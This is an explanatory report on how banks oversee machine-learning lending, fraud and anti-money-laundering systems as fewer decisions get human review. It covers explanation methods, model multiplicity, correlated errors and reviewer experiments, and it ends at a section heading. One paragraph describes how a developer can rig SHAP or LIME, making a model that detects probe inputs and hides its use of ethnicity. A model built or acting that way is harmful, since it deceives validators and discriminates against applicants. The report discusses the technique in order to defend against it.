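# Managing the risk of machine-learning decision systems in banks when fewer decisions are reviewed by people

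## What changes when people no longer check each decision

A bank's decision system is the software and rules that turn data about a customer or a payment into an action, such as granting a loan or blocking a card. Many of these systems now contain a machine-learning model, which is a program that derives rules from past cases, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote. Banks use these systems to approve loans, stop card fraud, sort money-laundering alerts, set credit limits and collect overdue debts.

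Staff used to review each case before the bank acted on many of these decisions, but they now review a shrinking share. As they review fewer cases, the bank becomes more exposed to model risk, the potential for loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The bank still has to find its mistakes, either earlier, when it designs and tests the system, or later, when it monitors the results.

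### The parts of a decision system

When someone applies for a personal loan, the system first gathers its input data: the applicant's stated income, existing debts, and record at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from lenders. The model turns these into a score, which estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, or default. The system compares the score with one or more cut-offs, the scores at which its action changes, for example from approve to decline. It also applies policy rules regardless of the score. For example, a bank may refuse everyone under 18, or any loan whose instalments would take up too much of the borrower's income. Finally, the system makes an offer, refuses the loan, or refers the application to a person.

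Any one part of a decision system can fail while the others work properly. If a credit bureau starts to report debts in pence instead of pounds, a sound model will produce nonsense. A bank that loosens its cut-off to win customers can lose money even if its scores are accurate. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a similar view of generative AI (models that produce text and other content) among members of the Consortium, a forum of financial firms, technology companies and academics that the Bank convenes. The members wanted firms to test the whole system as well as its elements, since the models inside it can change independently of one another.

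The same chain serves quite different jobs.

| Use | What the model estimates | What the system does | When the bank learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | Chance of default | Approves, declines or refers | Months or years later; never for applicants it declined |
| Card fraud | Chance that a payment is fraudulent | Lets it through, holds it or blocks it | Days or weeks later, when the cardholder complains |
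| Money-laundering alerts | Chance that an alert deserves investigation | Closes it or passes it to an investigator | Often never |
| Credit limits | Chance of default at a higher limit | Raises, keeps or cuts the limit | Months later |
| Collections | Chance that a customer in arrears will pay | Chooses a text, a call or a payment plan | Weeks or months later |

These uses differ as much in how quickly a decision is needed as in subject. Shoppers will wait only a few seconds for a card payment to be approved, so people never reviewed every payment; fraud teams reviewed the ones a system had flagged. Loan applicants would wait days, so lenders had time to have someone read every file.

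### How a model learns from past cases

To train a lending model, a bank takes loans that it granted some years ago. It records what it knew about each one on the day of the application and labels the loan 1 if the borrower defaulted or 0 if the borrower repaid. A training program then searches for a formula that estimates the label well from the facts known at the start. Learning from labelled cases is usually called supervised learning, and *The application of Artificial Intelligence in banks* (Tammenga, 2020) uses loan default as an example of it.

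"Good" has an exact meaning here. If *p* is the estimated chance of default and *y* is the label, a common penalty for a single loan is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

When the model gives a loan a 5% chance of default, the penalty is about 0.05 if the borrower repays and about 3.0 if the borrower defaults, so the penalty for a confident mistake is large. Training adjusts the formula to reduce the average penalty. Developers then test the result on loans they kept out of training, to check that the model has not just memorised its examples.

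*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses. A gradient-boosting model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each new tree corrects some of the error the earlier trees left.

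A model built this way can only project the past forward, as Tammenga notes, and it is based only on what the bank recorded. Applicants the bank turned down have no label, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call this gap selective labels. In money-laundering work, the labels are often earlier investigators' verdicts, so once a model closes alerts by itself, the bank stops producing some of the verdicts it would need to train the next model.

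### What the underwriters did

Consider an invented bank that receives 120,000 applications for personal loans a year. Its 40 underwriters, the staff who judge applications, used to review 3,000 each, or 13 to 14 per working day. A manual review costs £25, so reviewing every application cost £3 million a year. The bank earns £600 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £6,000 on a default. Reviews therefore pay for themselves if they prevent one default in every 240 applications without turning away customers who would have repaid. Each such customer turned away costs the bank £600, as much as 24 reviews.

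The bank now has a model that can score all 120,000 applications in minutes. Before it stops having underwriters review them, it needs to list what those reviews provided.

- They caught errors. An underwriter who reads that a school caretaker earns £310,000 suspects an extra zero. The model will process the figure as it stands unless someone has written a rule against it. How often reviewers do catch mistakes is an empirical matter, and researchers have tested it.
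- They found facts that the data lacked. A phone call can reveal that three missed payments date from a stay in hospital, or that the applicant's employer is about to close.
- They noticed new patterns. Twelve applications in a week with the same employer's phone number look odd to people who share an office, even if no field in the database records the oddity. Some patterns escape any single bank: AI Consortium members warned in June, according to the Bank of England, that related errors may spread slowly across firms and become visible only when someone compares them.
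- They gave reasons. An underwriter's note on the file let a customer contest the decision and let a manager check it. Software can produce a partial substitute. In the 2024 survey 81% of firms using AI employed some method of explaining their models, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. That shows what moved the score, but it doesn't show that the movement was justified.
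- They slowed things down. If a bad lending policy reaches the desks on Monday, 40 people will have applied it to some 550 files by the evening, and one of them may already have complained.

Delay in making decisions can be useful because it gives people time to raise an alarm and stop a faulty system. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion of how AI could shorten decision times so much that the usual ways of raising an alarm, and even an emergency off-switch, might be too slow. The minutes also record a worry that the off-switch might halt payments across the financial system along with the faulty software.

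The hypothetical bank paid its underwriters to identify bad loans. Most of the other benefits of their work were by-products, so they are easy to leave out of a business case that includes the £3 million saving.

### In the loop and on the loop

When a model does the scoring, a human in the loop reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the running system and has the authority and the practical means to intervene. The 40 underwriters were in the loop for every application. If the bank keeps some of them for doubtful cases, they remain in the loop for those. For all other applications, somebody has to be on the loop, following approval rates, defaults and complaints, and able to suspend lending the same day. A manager who sees a monthly report and needs a committee's consent to stop anything does not fill this role in practice.

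Regulators and banks have both begun to doubt how far they can rely on a human in the loop. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants saw the rise of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, as a challenge to this arrangement. Several wanted more effort put into testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Officials at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have gone further. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI and want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process.

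These doubts apply mainly to generative AI and agents. A lending model that returns one number from a fixed set of inputs is easier to supervise, but the volume of decisions is just as much of a practical problem.

### Three lines of defence

Banks already have a customary way of dividing responsibility for the entire process, called the three lines of defence. The business that takes a risk owns and manages it, separate risk and compliance functions oversee it, and internal audit gives independent assurance that the arrangement works. In the invented bank, the head of personal lending owns the loan system. A model-risk team that had no part in building the system validates it, which means testing and criticising it independently. Internal audit later examines whether both did their jobs.

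Tammenga collects several criticisms of the three lines of defence model. Having three groups watch for trouble can create a false sense of security, since each may rely on the others. The business line has to bring in revenue, which can conflict with caution, and the second line may lack the skill or independence to challenge it. Defenders reply that banks have strengthened the system since the 2008 financial crisis. Machine learning adds a further complication because risk functions sometimes help build the models. Tammenga proposes that a separate function oversee these models.

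When underwriters, who belong to the first line, are removed, much of the checking they did case by case passes to the people who validate the system's design, and that group is already stretched. Participants at the Bank of England roundtables said that caution in second-line functions may delay AI deployment, and they attributed this caution partly to a shortage of expertise. They disagreed about whether it was excessive.

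### How far automation has gone

The best recent evidence for the United Kingdom comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series. The Bank again ran the survey jointly with the FCA, and the two regulators published it on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. The results describe only the participating firms, and the regulators did not present them as a full picture of the sector.

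Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents for decision support, where the agent informs a person who decides. At 46% of firms, agents carried out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which start and complete actions with limited human involvement as they run. The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have agents at several levels.

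The four levels describe agents, and a conventional model that declines a loan or blocks a card need not be one, so the levels do not show that people still check nearly everything. The 2024 survey of 118 firms covered AI of every kind and counted uses instead of firms. It found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of uses and fully autonomous decisions in 2%. The match with the 2026 figure of 2% is a coincidence, because the two measure different things. Neither figure gives the share of decisions that a person sees. In the 2024 survey, a fraud model that scores every card payment at a large bank counts as one use, and so does a tool that sorts a small team's post.

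Adoption of AI has clearly risen. In DIGIT, 86% of responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in euro-area banks' uses of AI between 2023 and 2024, including credit scoring and fraud detection. In most places, adoption of agents is less advanced. In a global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, about 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. The British figure of 80% includes agents that only advise, and firms with a lot to report may also be more likely to finish a long questionnaire. Even among the British firms, no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task such as starting payments or approving outcomes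 for customers.

Firms are more likely to have written rules for AI than to check the systems they are running. In the full survey, 94% of firms had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Weak monitoring matters more when a bank stops having people review decisions, because those reviewers could have caught some of the errors that monitoring missed.

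Banks' most important systems increasingly come from outside suppliers. Firms rate their systems by materiality, which is how much depends on a model, judged by its purpose and the size of what it affects. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that firms gave the high rating to about 7% of their systems, down from 16% in 2024. The number of high-materiality systems still rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled, with much of the growth in less critical tools. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the high-materiality systems, up from 35%. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

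## Why learned decision processes are harder to oversee than human ones

A bank often cannot inspect the inner workings of a model it buys. Even if it builds the model itself and can read every line of code, it may struggle to explain why the model turned down a particular applicant. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people looking at them, and the complexity of what a learning program produces.

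### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Suppliers keep formulas and training data secret to protect their business, but a contract can give the bank access. Regulators differ on what a bank should do when the supplier refuses. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares several countries' guidance. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model bought from a supplier as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. American guidance lets a bank adapt its validation, for instance by relying more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the score changes.

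A bank can reduce gaps in skill through hiring, training and documentation. In *AI model risk*, Souza (2022) uses the term "transferability risk" for a failure to pass on knowledge of a model's design and limits to users, validators or regulators. Good documentation lowers this risk, but it can't ensure that readers can follow everything in it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once.

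Suppose the invented bank uses a gradient-boosting model with 500 trees of three questions each. To score one applicant, the program works through 1,500 questions and adds up 500 numbers. The developers can print out all of it, but it is too much to keep in mind at once. The same income may also raise the score in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the other answers. The underwriters' old manual may have been long, but a person wrote each rule in it, and the bank could ask that person the reason for it.

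Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings, and explainable if a person can be given reasons for its output. A model with 500 decision trees is explainable at best, and banks rely on separate software to produce the explanations.

### How SHAP and LIME assign credit

A model might give an applicant with two missed payments and high debts a 12% chance of default. To explain the score, an analyst can run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data.

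| Missed payments | Debts | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 4% |
| Two | Low | 7% |
| None | High | 6% |
| Two | High | 12% |

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a reference case, here the applicant at 4%, and divides the gap of 8 percentage points between the two inputs. If the analyst changes missed payments first, they add 3 points and debts then add 5. In the other order, debts add 2 and missed payments add 6. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so missed payments get (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 points and debts get (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5. With ten inputs there are over 3.6 million orders, so software has to take shortcuts.

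The shares always add up to the gap between the refused applicant and the reference, but that gap depends on the reference chosen. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with applicants who passed. Suppose the successful applicant had no missed payments but equally high debts. The gap is then 6 points, all attributed to missed payments. If the successful applicant instead had two missed payments and low debts, the gap is 5 points, all attributed to debts. The bank could truthfully give either missed payments or debts as the only reason for the refusal. Averaging over many successful applicants, as the paper does, makes the explanation less dependent on any one of them, but someone still has to choose the group.

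LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Copies closer to the original get more weight. If the analyst gives almost no weight to the copy that differs in both missed payments and debts, LIME assigns 6 points to missed payments and 5 to debts. If all four versions count equally, it assigns 4.5 and 3.5, as SHAP did. The analyst has to choose how quickly the weight falls as copies differ more from the original, because the loan data don't determine it.

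A bank can give a counterfactual explanation by describing the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For example, it could tell a rejected applicant that they might have got the loan with lower debts. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such explanations may suit ordinary customers better than a technical account of the model.

### When explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against.

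The researchers then compared six explanation methods. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 inputs, than on data about criminal defendants, with seven. The researchers suggest that extra inputs leave more room for disagreement, which would make the problem worse for lenders that use hundreds. Separately, they showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

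*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a credit-risk model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. This disagreement matters because the law often requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision.

When two methods of explaining a model disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), who work in the Bank of England's model review division, tested such methods on synthetic data for which they knew the true importance of each input. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, fitted four types of model, and repeated the exercise 500 times. When the inputs were unrelated, SHAP, LIME and two other methods ranked them almost perfectly. When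 the inputs were mildly correlated (a median correlation of about 0.2), the typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

Correlated inputs can mislead both a model and the method used to explain it. Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, so some of the mismatch may come from the fitted models rather than the explanation method. A validator who wants to know what the model does should distinguish these two sources of error, though either one gives a manager a poor answer about what causes default.

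Some explanations are steadier than others. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit-card data from Taiwan, the strongest and weakest predictors kept similar SHAP ranks across models, while the ranks of those in between varied considerably. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports a stability index for LIME on German loan data, with higher values for steadier explanations. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored 0.79, while three gradient-boosting programs scored between 0.64 and 0.71.

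A dishonest developer can also rig an explanation. SHAP and LIME query the model about made-up applicants, some of them implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The developer can add code that detects the implausible applicants and scores them by income, while scoring real applicants by ethnicity. The explanation will then attribute the scores to income. Krishna and colleagues cite demonstrations that both methods can be attacked, and *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which a model with manipulated explanations behaves just as the original did on the data. A bank has most reason to worry when its supplier provides both the model and the explanations.

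Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model, because there is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct. Using several methods helps only if the bank decides beforehand what to do when they conflict. The BIS says supervisors also lack common, practical guidance, and it is building prototype explanation tools with authorities in Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia.

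### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even a perfect explanation would describe only the model the bank happened to get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good test results. The random numbers used to start training can be enough to determine which model it produces.

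Researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict which versions would do best on the pixelated ones. Although the versions were equally accurate on the ordinary images, pairs of them disagreed on 16% of those images. The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. These versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

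The researchers also built 1,000 simple linear formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes, a task closer than photo analysis to working from a table of incomes and debts. Many genetic markers nearly duplicate one another, so the researchers could swap them with hardly any loss of accuracy among British participants. The formulas' accuracy varied much more among other participants, and performance in the first group was a poor guide to performance in the second (a correlation of 0.135).

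Financial records also contain variables that carry much the same information. Years at the current address and the age of the oldest bank account, for example, both tend to be higher for people with settled lives. One loan model may give weight to the address and another to the account, and the test data may not show any difference between the models. If the bank then starts lending to people who have just moved for work, the first model will give them lower scores for it and the second won't. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an extreme case in which two credit-scoring models made identical predictions, although one was influenced by gender and the other was based on variables such as income and tax history.

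Underspecification can affect applicants even when the population stays the same. One model may refuse a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that the applicant may then have grounds to question the decision. Ambiguity, a common measure of this disagreement, is the share of people who would get a different outcome from at least one equally good model. It can overstate the problem because it counts a person even if only one model among thousands gives a different outcome. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of scores for the risk of reoffending, concludes that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many good models make largely the same predictions. A bank can get a rough idea of how much its own decisions are affected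 if it retrains its model a few dozen times and counts the decisions that change.

### One mistake, repeated 12,000 times

Forty underwriters make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one. Suppose each has a 5% chance of misreading the lending policy in a way that spoils 10% of their cases for the year. Each handles 3,000 applications, so one misreading produces 300 errors. On average two of the 40 will misread the policy, which gives 600 expected errors. If they err independently, the standard deviation is

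300 × √(40 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 410

Now give a single model the same 5% chance of a fault that spoils 10% of its decisions. It handles all 120,000 applications, so the fault produces 12,000 errors or none. The expected number is still 600, but the standard deviation is

12,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2,600

| | 40 independent underwriters | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 600 | 600 |
| Standard deviation | About 410 | About 2,600 |
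| Chance of no such errors | 13% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 1,500 | 1.4% | 5% |
| Chance of 12,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

The model will look better in most years, and a manager who judges it by a few good years will learn little about a bad year. If every error turned away a customer who would have repaid, 12,000 errors would cost £7.2 million, more than twice the annual cost of the old reviews.

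Real underwriters are only partly independent. They attend the same training, read the same manual and ask the same supervisor. If the correlation between any two underwriters' misreadings is *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

300 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × (40 + 40 × 39 × *ρ*))

A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 915, and one of 0.2 to about 1,230. The human arrangement is still less exposed than the model, but the gap is smaller than the simple calculation implies.

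Differences among people also make errors easier to find. If one of 40 underwriters refuses far more applicants than the rest, a supervisor can see it in a weekly report. The supervisor can't make this comparison when a single model makes all the decisions.

The bank could restore some variety by running several models together. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a system that sends a case to a person when a group of equally accurate models gives an unstable answer. Far fewer errors went unchecked than with one model, while referrals rose moderately. They also warn that models can agree and be wrong together. If the credit bureau starts reporting debts in pence, every model that reads its data will receive the same bad figures.

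### Speed and the loss of objectors

A model that decides loan applications can make errors only as fast as applications arrive. If a bank receives about 10,000 a month, a fault that spoils 10% of decisions affects about 1,000 applicants a month. If the first defaults take a year to appear, the bank will have made about 12,000 errors before any show up in its losses. Errors in credit limits can spread faster because a model can reassess every existing customer overnight.

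Models can also change faster than people can check them. Souza argues that model risk tends to spread and grow because banks use AI models at scale and because the models are complex and quickly revised. The speed of revision matters most for models that keep learning from new data while in use. Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022), in *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*, see a case for using such models against fraud and money laundering, where criminals keep adapting. They consider these models more questionable for credit decisions, which change more slowly and require more transparency.

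Human underwriters had to apply each new policy themselves, and they could object to it. An underwriter told to refuse everyone on a temporary contract might have asked whether that included hospital doctors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the 2011 American guidance expected business staff to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs made no sense. Staff can do this only if they read the outputs. A bank that removes its underwriters can give the job to a smaller team, but that team will see summaries instead of applicants' files.

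### The case against human judgement

People are hard to oversee too, and a fair comparison has to include their faults. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurer that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Loan officers may be more consistent than underwriters setting premiums, but few banks have checked. Scattered errors partly cancel out in a bank's total losses, but an applicant may still be refused a loan that another officer would have approved.

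The reasons people give for their decisions are also less reliable than they sound. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Underwriters may likewise sincerely record reasons they came up with after deciding, whereas SHAP at least calculates its explanations from the model that made the decision.

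A bank can experiment on a model in ways it can't on its staff. It can raise an applicant's income by £1,000, hold everything else fixed and see whether the estimated chance of default falls. Cickovic and Serafino suggest structured "what if" tests like this to go beyond ranking inputs. After correcting a fault, the bank can also run last year's 120,000 applications through the model again and list every decision that changes, whereas underwriters can't decide an old case again as if they had never seen it. To do this, the bank must have kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, and someone must look at the results.

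Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues go further, arguing that a full validation, including tests for unfair bias, should uncover every significant model risk whatever the type of model, and that the tests should follow from the problem to be solved. They worked for two consultancies and a chip-maker, which stand to gain if banks adopt more AI. They are right about how to choose the tests, since a neural network and a simple scorecard that approve the same loans should be checked for the same things. Their claim that validation will find everything significant is harder to accept. D'Amour and colleagues' models passed the standard test equally well, and differed only when the researchers tried unfamiliar conditions. Validators can also test unfamiliar conditions, but only those they think of, and the underwriters sometimes noticed things that nobody had thought to test.

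### Models that people can read

A bank can avoid much of the trouble with explanations by choosing an interpretable model. A short decision tree is one example. Another is a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debts) + *f*₃(missed payments) + …

Here *p* is the chance of default and *b* is a constant. A validator can plot each curve and ask why, for instance, the estimated risk rises between incomes of £40,000 and £45,000, without needing a second program to approximate what the model is doing.

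However, a purely additive formula misses interactions between inputs. A formula that matched the first three rows of the table above would give the applicant with both problems a 10.3% chance of default, while the complex model gave 12%. Developers can add a term for that pair of inputs, but every added term makes the model harder to read.

The accuracy a bank gives up by using a simpler model varies from case to case. François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens, in *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), compared simple and complex models on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy on almost 70% of them. Complexity did matter on the rest, so a bank needs to run the comparison on its own data. It can also work out how much money the difference is worth. If the complex model let the invented bank replace 100 loans that default with 100 that customers repay, the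 gain would be 100 × (£6,000 + £600), or £660,000 a year. If the gain were only £20,000, the bank would have little reason to accept a model that its staff can't read.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want developers to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms simpler ones in various scenarios. They would let supervisors waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model is clearly and significantly better and the shortfall in explanation is limited. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions.

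An interpretable model can still repeat one mistake 12,000 times. The gene formulas that behaved so differently outside the British group, for example, were simple linear ones. But a validator has a better chance of spotting an odd curve in an interpretable model before launch.

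## How well human reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Validators will miss some faults, which will then affect live decisions. An underwriter who checks the model's recommendations may still catch these faults, and that is the main reason for having people review decisions. Researchers have tested how well reviewers do this in experiments with lenders, bank staff and members of the public. Reviewers did best when they had information the model lacked, and they often did badly when they saw only the same data as the model.

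### Underwriters against an automated system

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared human underwriters with an automated system at one of the ten biggest car lenders in the United States. When the lender, which buys loans from dealerships, introduced a system in 2013 that could decide applications alone, it randomly assigned each application either to the system or to human underwriters. The experiment covered about 2 million applications, which produced 140,000 loans.

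The profit rate was 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the machine's. The default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower on the machine's loans, a relative reduction of 6.8%. This implies that nearly 24% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so these borrowers were far riskier than most banks' customers. The machine's loans also carried a higher interest rate, by 0.44 percentage points a year, so better selection of borrowers may not explain all of the extra profit.

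Some of the underwriters' losses seem to have come from their incentives. The lender imposed restrictions, including a higher interest rate, on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who wanted to win business had a reason to favour risky borrowers who wanted just under 125%. Three years later, the default rate on loans just below that threshold was 8 percentage points lower for the machine than for the underwriters.

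The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the machine's stayed fairly steady. This weakens the case for automating the easy cases and keeping people for the hard ones. However, these underwriters were deciding cases themselves, which is a different job from checking a model's recommendations.

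### Letting lenders adjust the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment that more closely resembles human review. Their 428 lenders were trade creditors, companies that supply goods and let business customers pay later. All received credit scores and recommended credit limits from a neural network run by the company Credit2B. From December 2018, a randomly chosen half could also use an on-screen slider to raise or lower a customer's recommended limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

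Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. A default here meant a bill was up to 30 days late, which is much milder than failing to repay a bank loan. Lenders with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, relative to the other group.

The improvement came mainly from decisions about private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other borrowers, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders had learned about the less visible firms by dealing with them. In one comment on file, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. The model could make good use of information a firm published, but it had no access to such promises.

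Discretion worsened payment among customers whom many suppliers were competing for. Orders grew much faster in the slider group, so these lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. A model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for that trade-off, and a bank should decide whether it wants its reviewers to make it.

The experiment is a limited guide to bank lending. Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendations too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It lasted two months, which is too short to show how a loan book would perform. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

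At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of research on the company. Since then, officers have seen the model's recommendation before deciding. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed the lender's records in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. They found that officers added more profit beyond the model's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning information that is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of the owner's character. Officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. This fits the pattern in the American experiments, although the evidence here comes from records of ordinary lending.

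The instructions reviewers receive also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. There are far fewer trials with staff who review fraud or money-laundering alerts. A bank should be cautious about applying the lending results to these staff, who may have only minutes per alert and never learn whether their decisions were right.

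### When the model's advice is biased

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some participants predicted outcomes for loan applicants, and others predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. The researchers compared predictions made with and without a model's help, and varied how they presented the model's estimate.

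Almost every form of help made participants' predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's, and they didn't adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. They also showed racial bias in how they responded to it. Loan officers might do better than the public, but Green and Chen cite earlier studies in which people advised by an algorithm did better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. In those studies, departing from the algorithm's proposal, as bank staff do when they override a system's decision, did more harm than good on average.

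The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The study began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who stood in for applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. In the hiring version, applicants added up numbers for five minutes.

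Next, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third decided alone, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

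The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The advice still affected whom they chose. Participants without an AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI took on some of its bias and favoured men. Those with the fair AI showed no gender bias but were still biased over nationality.

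Based on this study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. However, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same facts about each applicant, so the professionals had no extra knowledge to contribute.

Reviewers did somewhat better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters. On a scale where higher scores mean fairer treatment of men and women, an AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters drew from those recommendations scored 0.791, and shortlists from recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves scored 0.813. Recruiters who looked through the recommendations before searching for themselves produced the fairest results. Recruiters therefore corrected much of the AI's bias, and may also have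 gained from seeing its suggestions.

### Why reviewers miss errors

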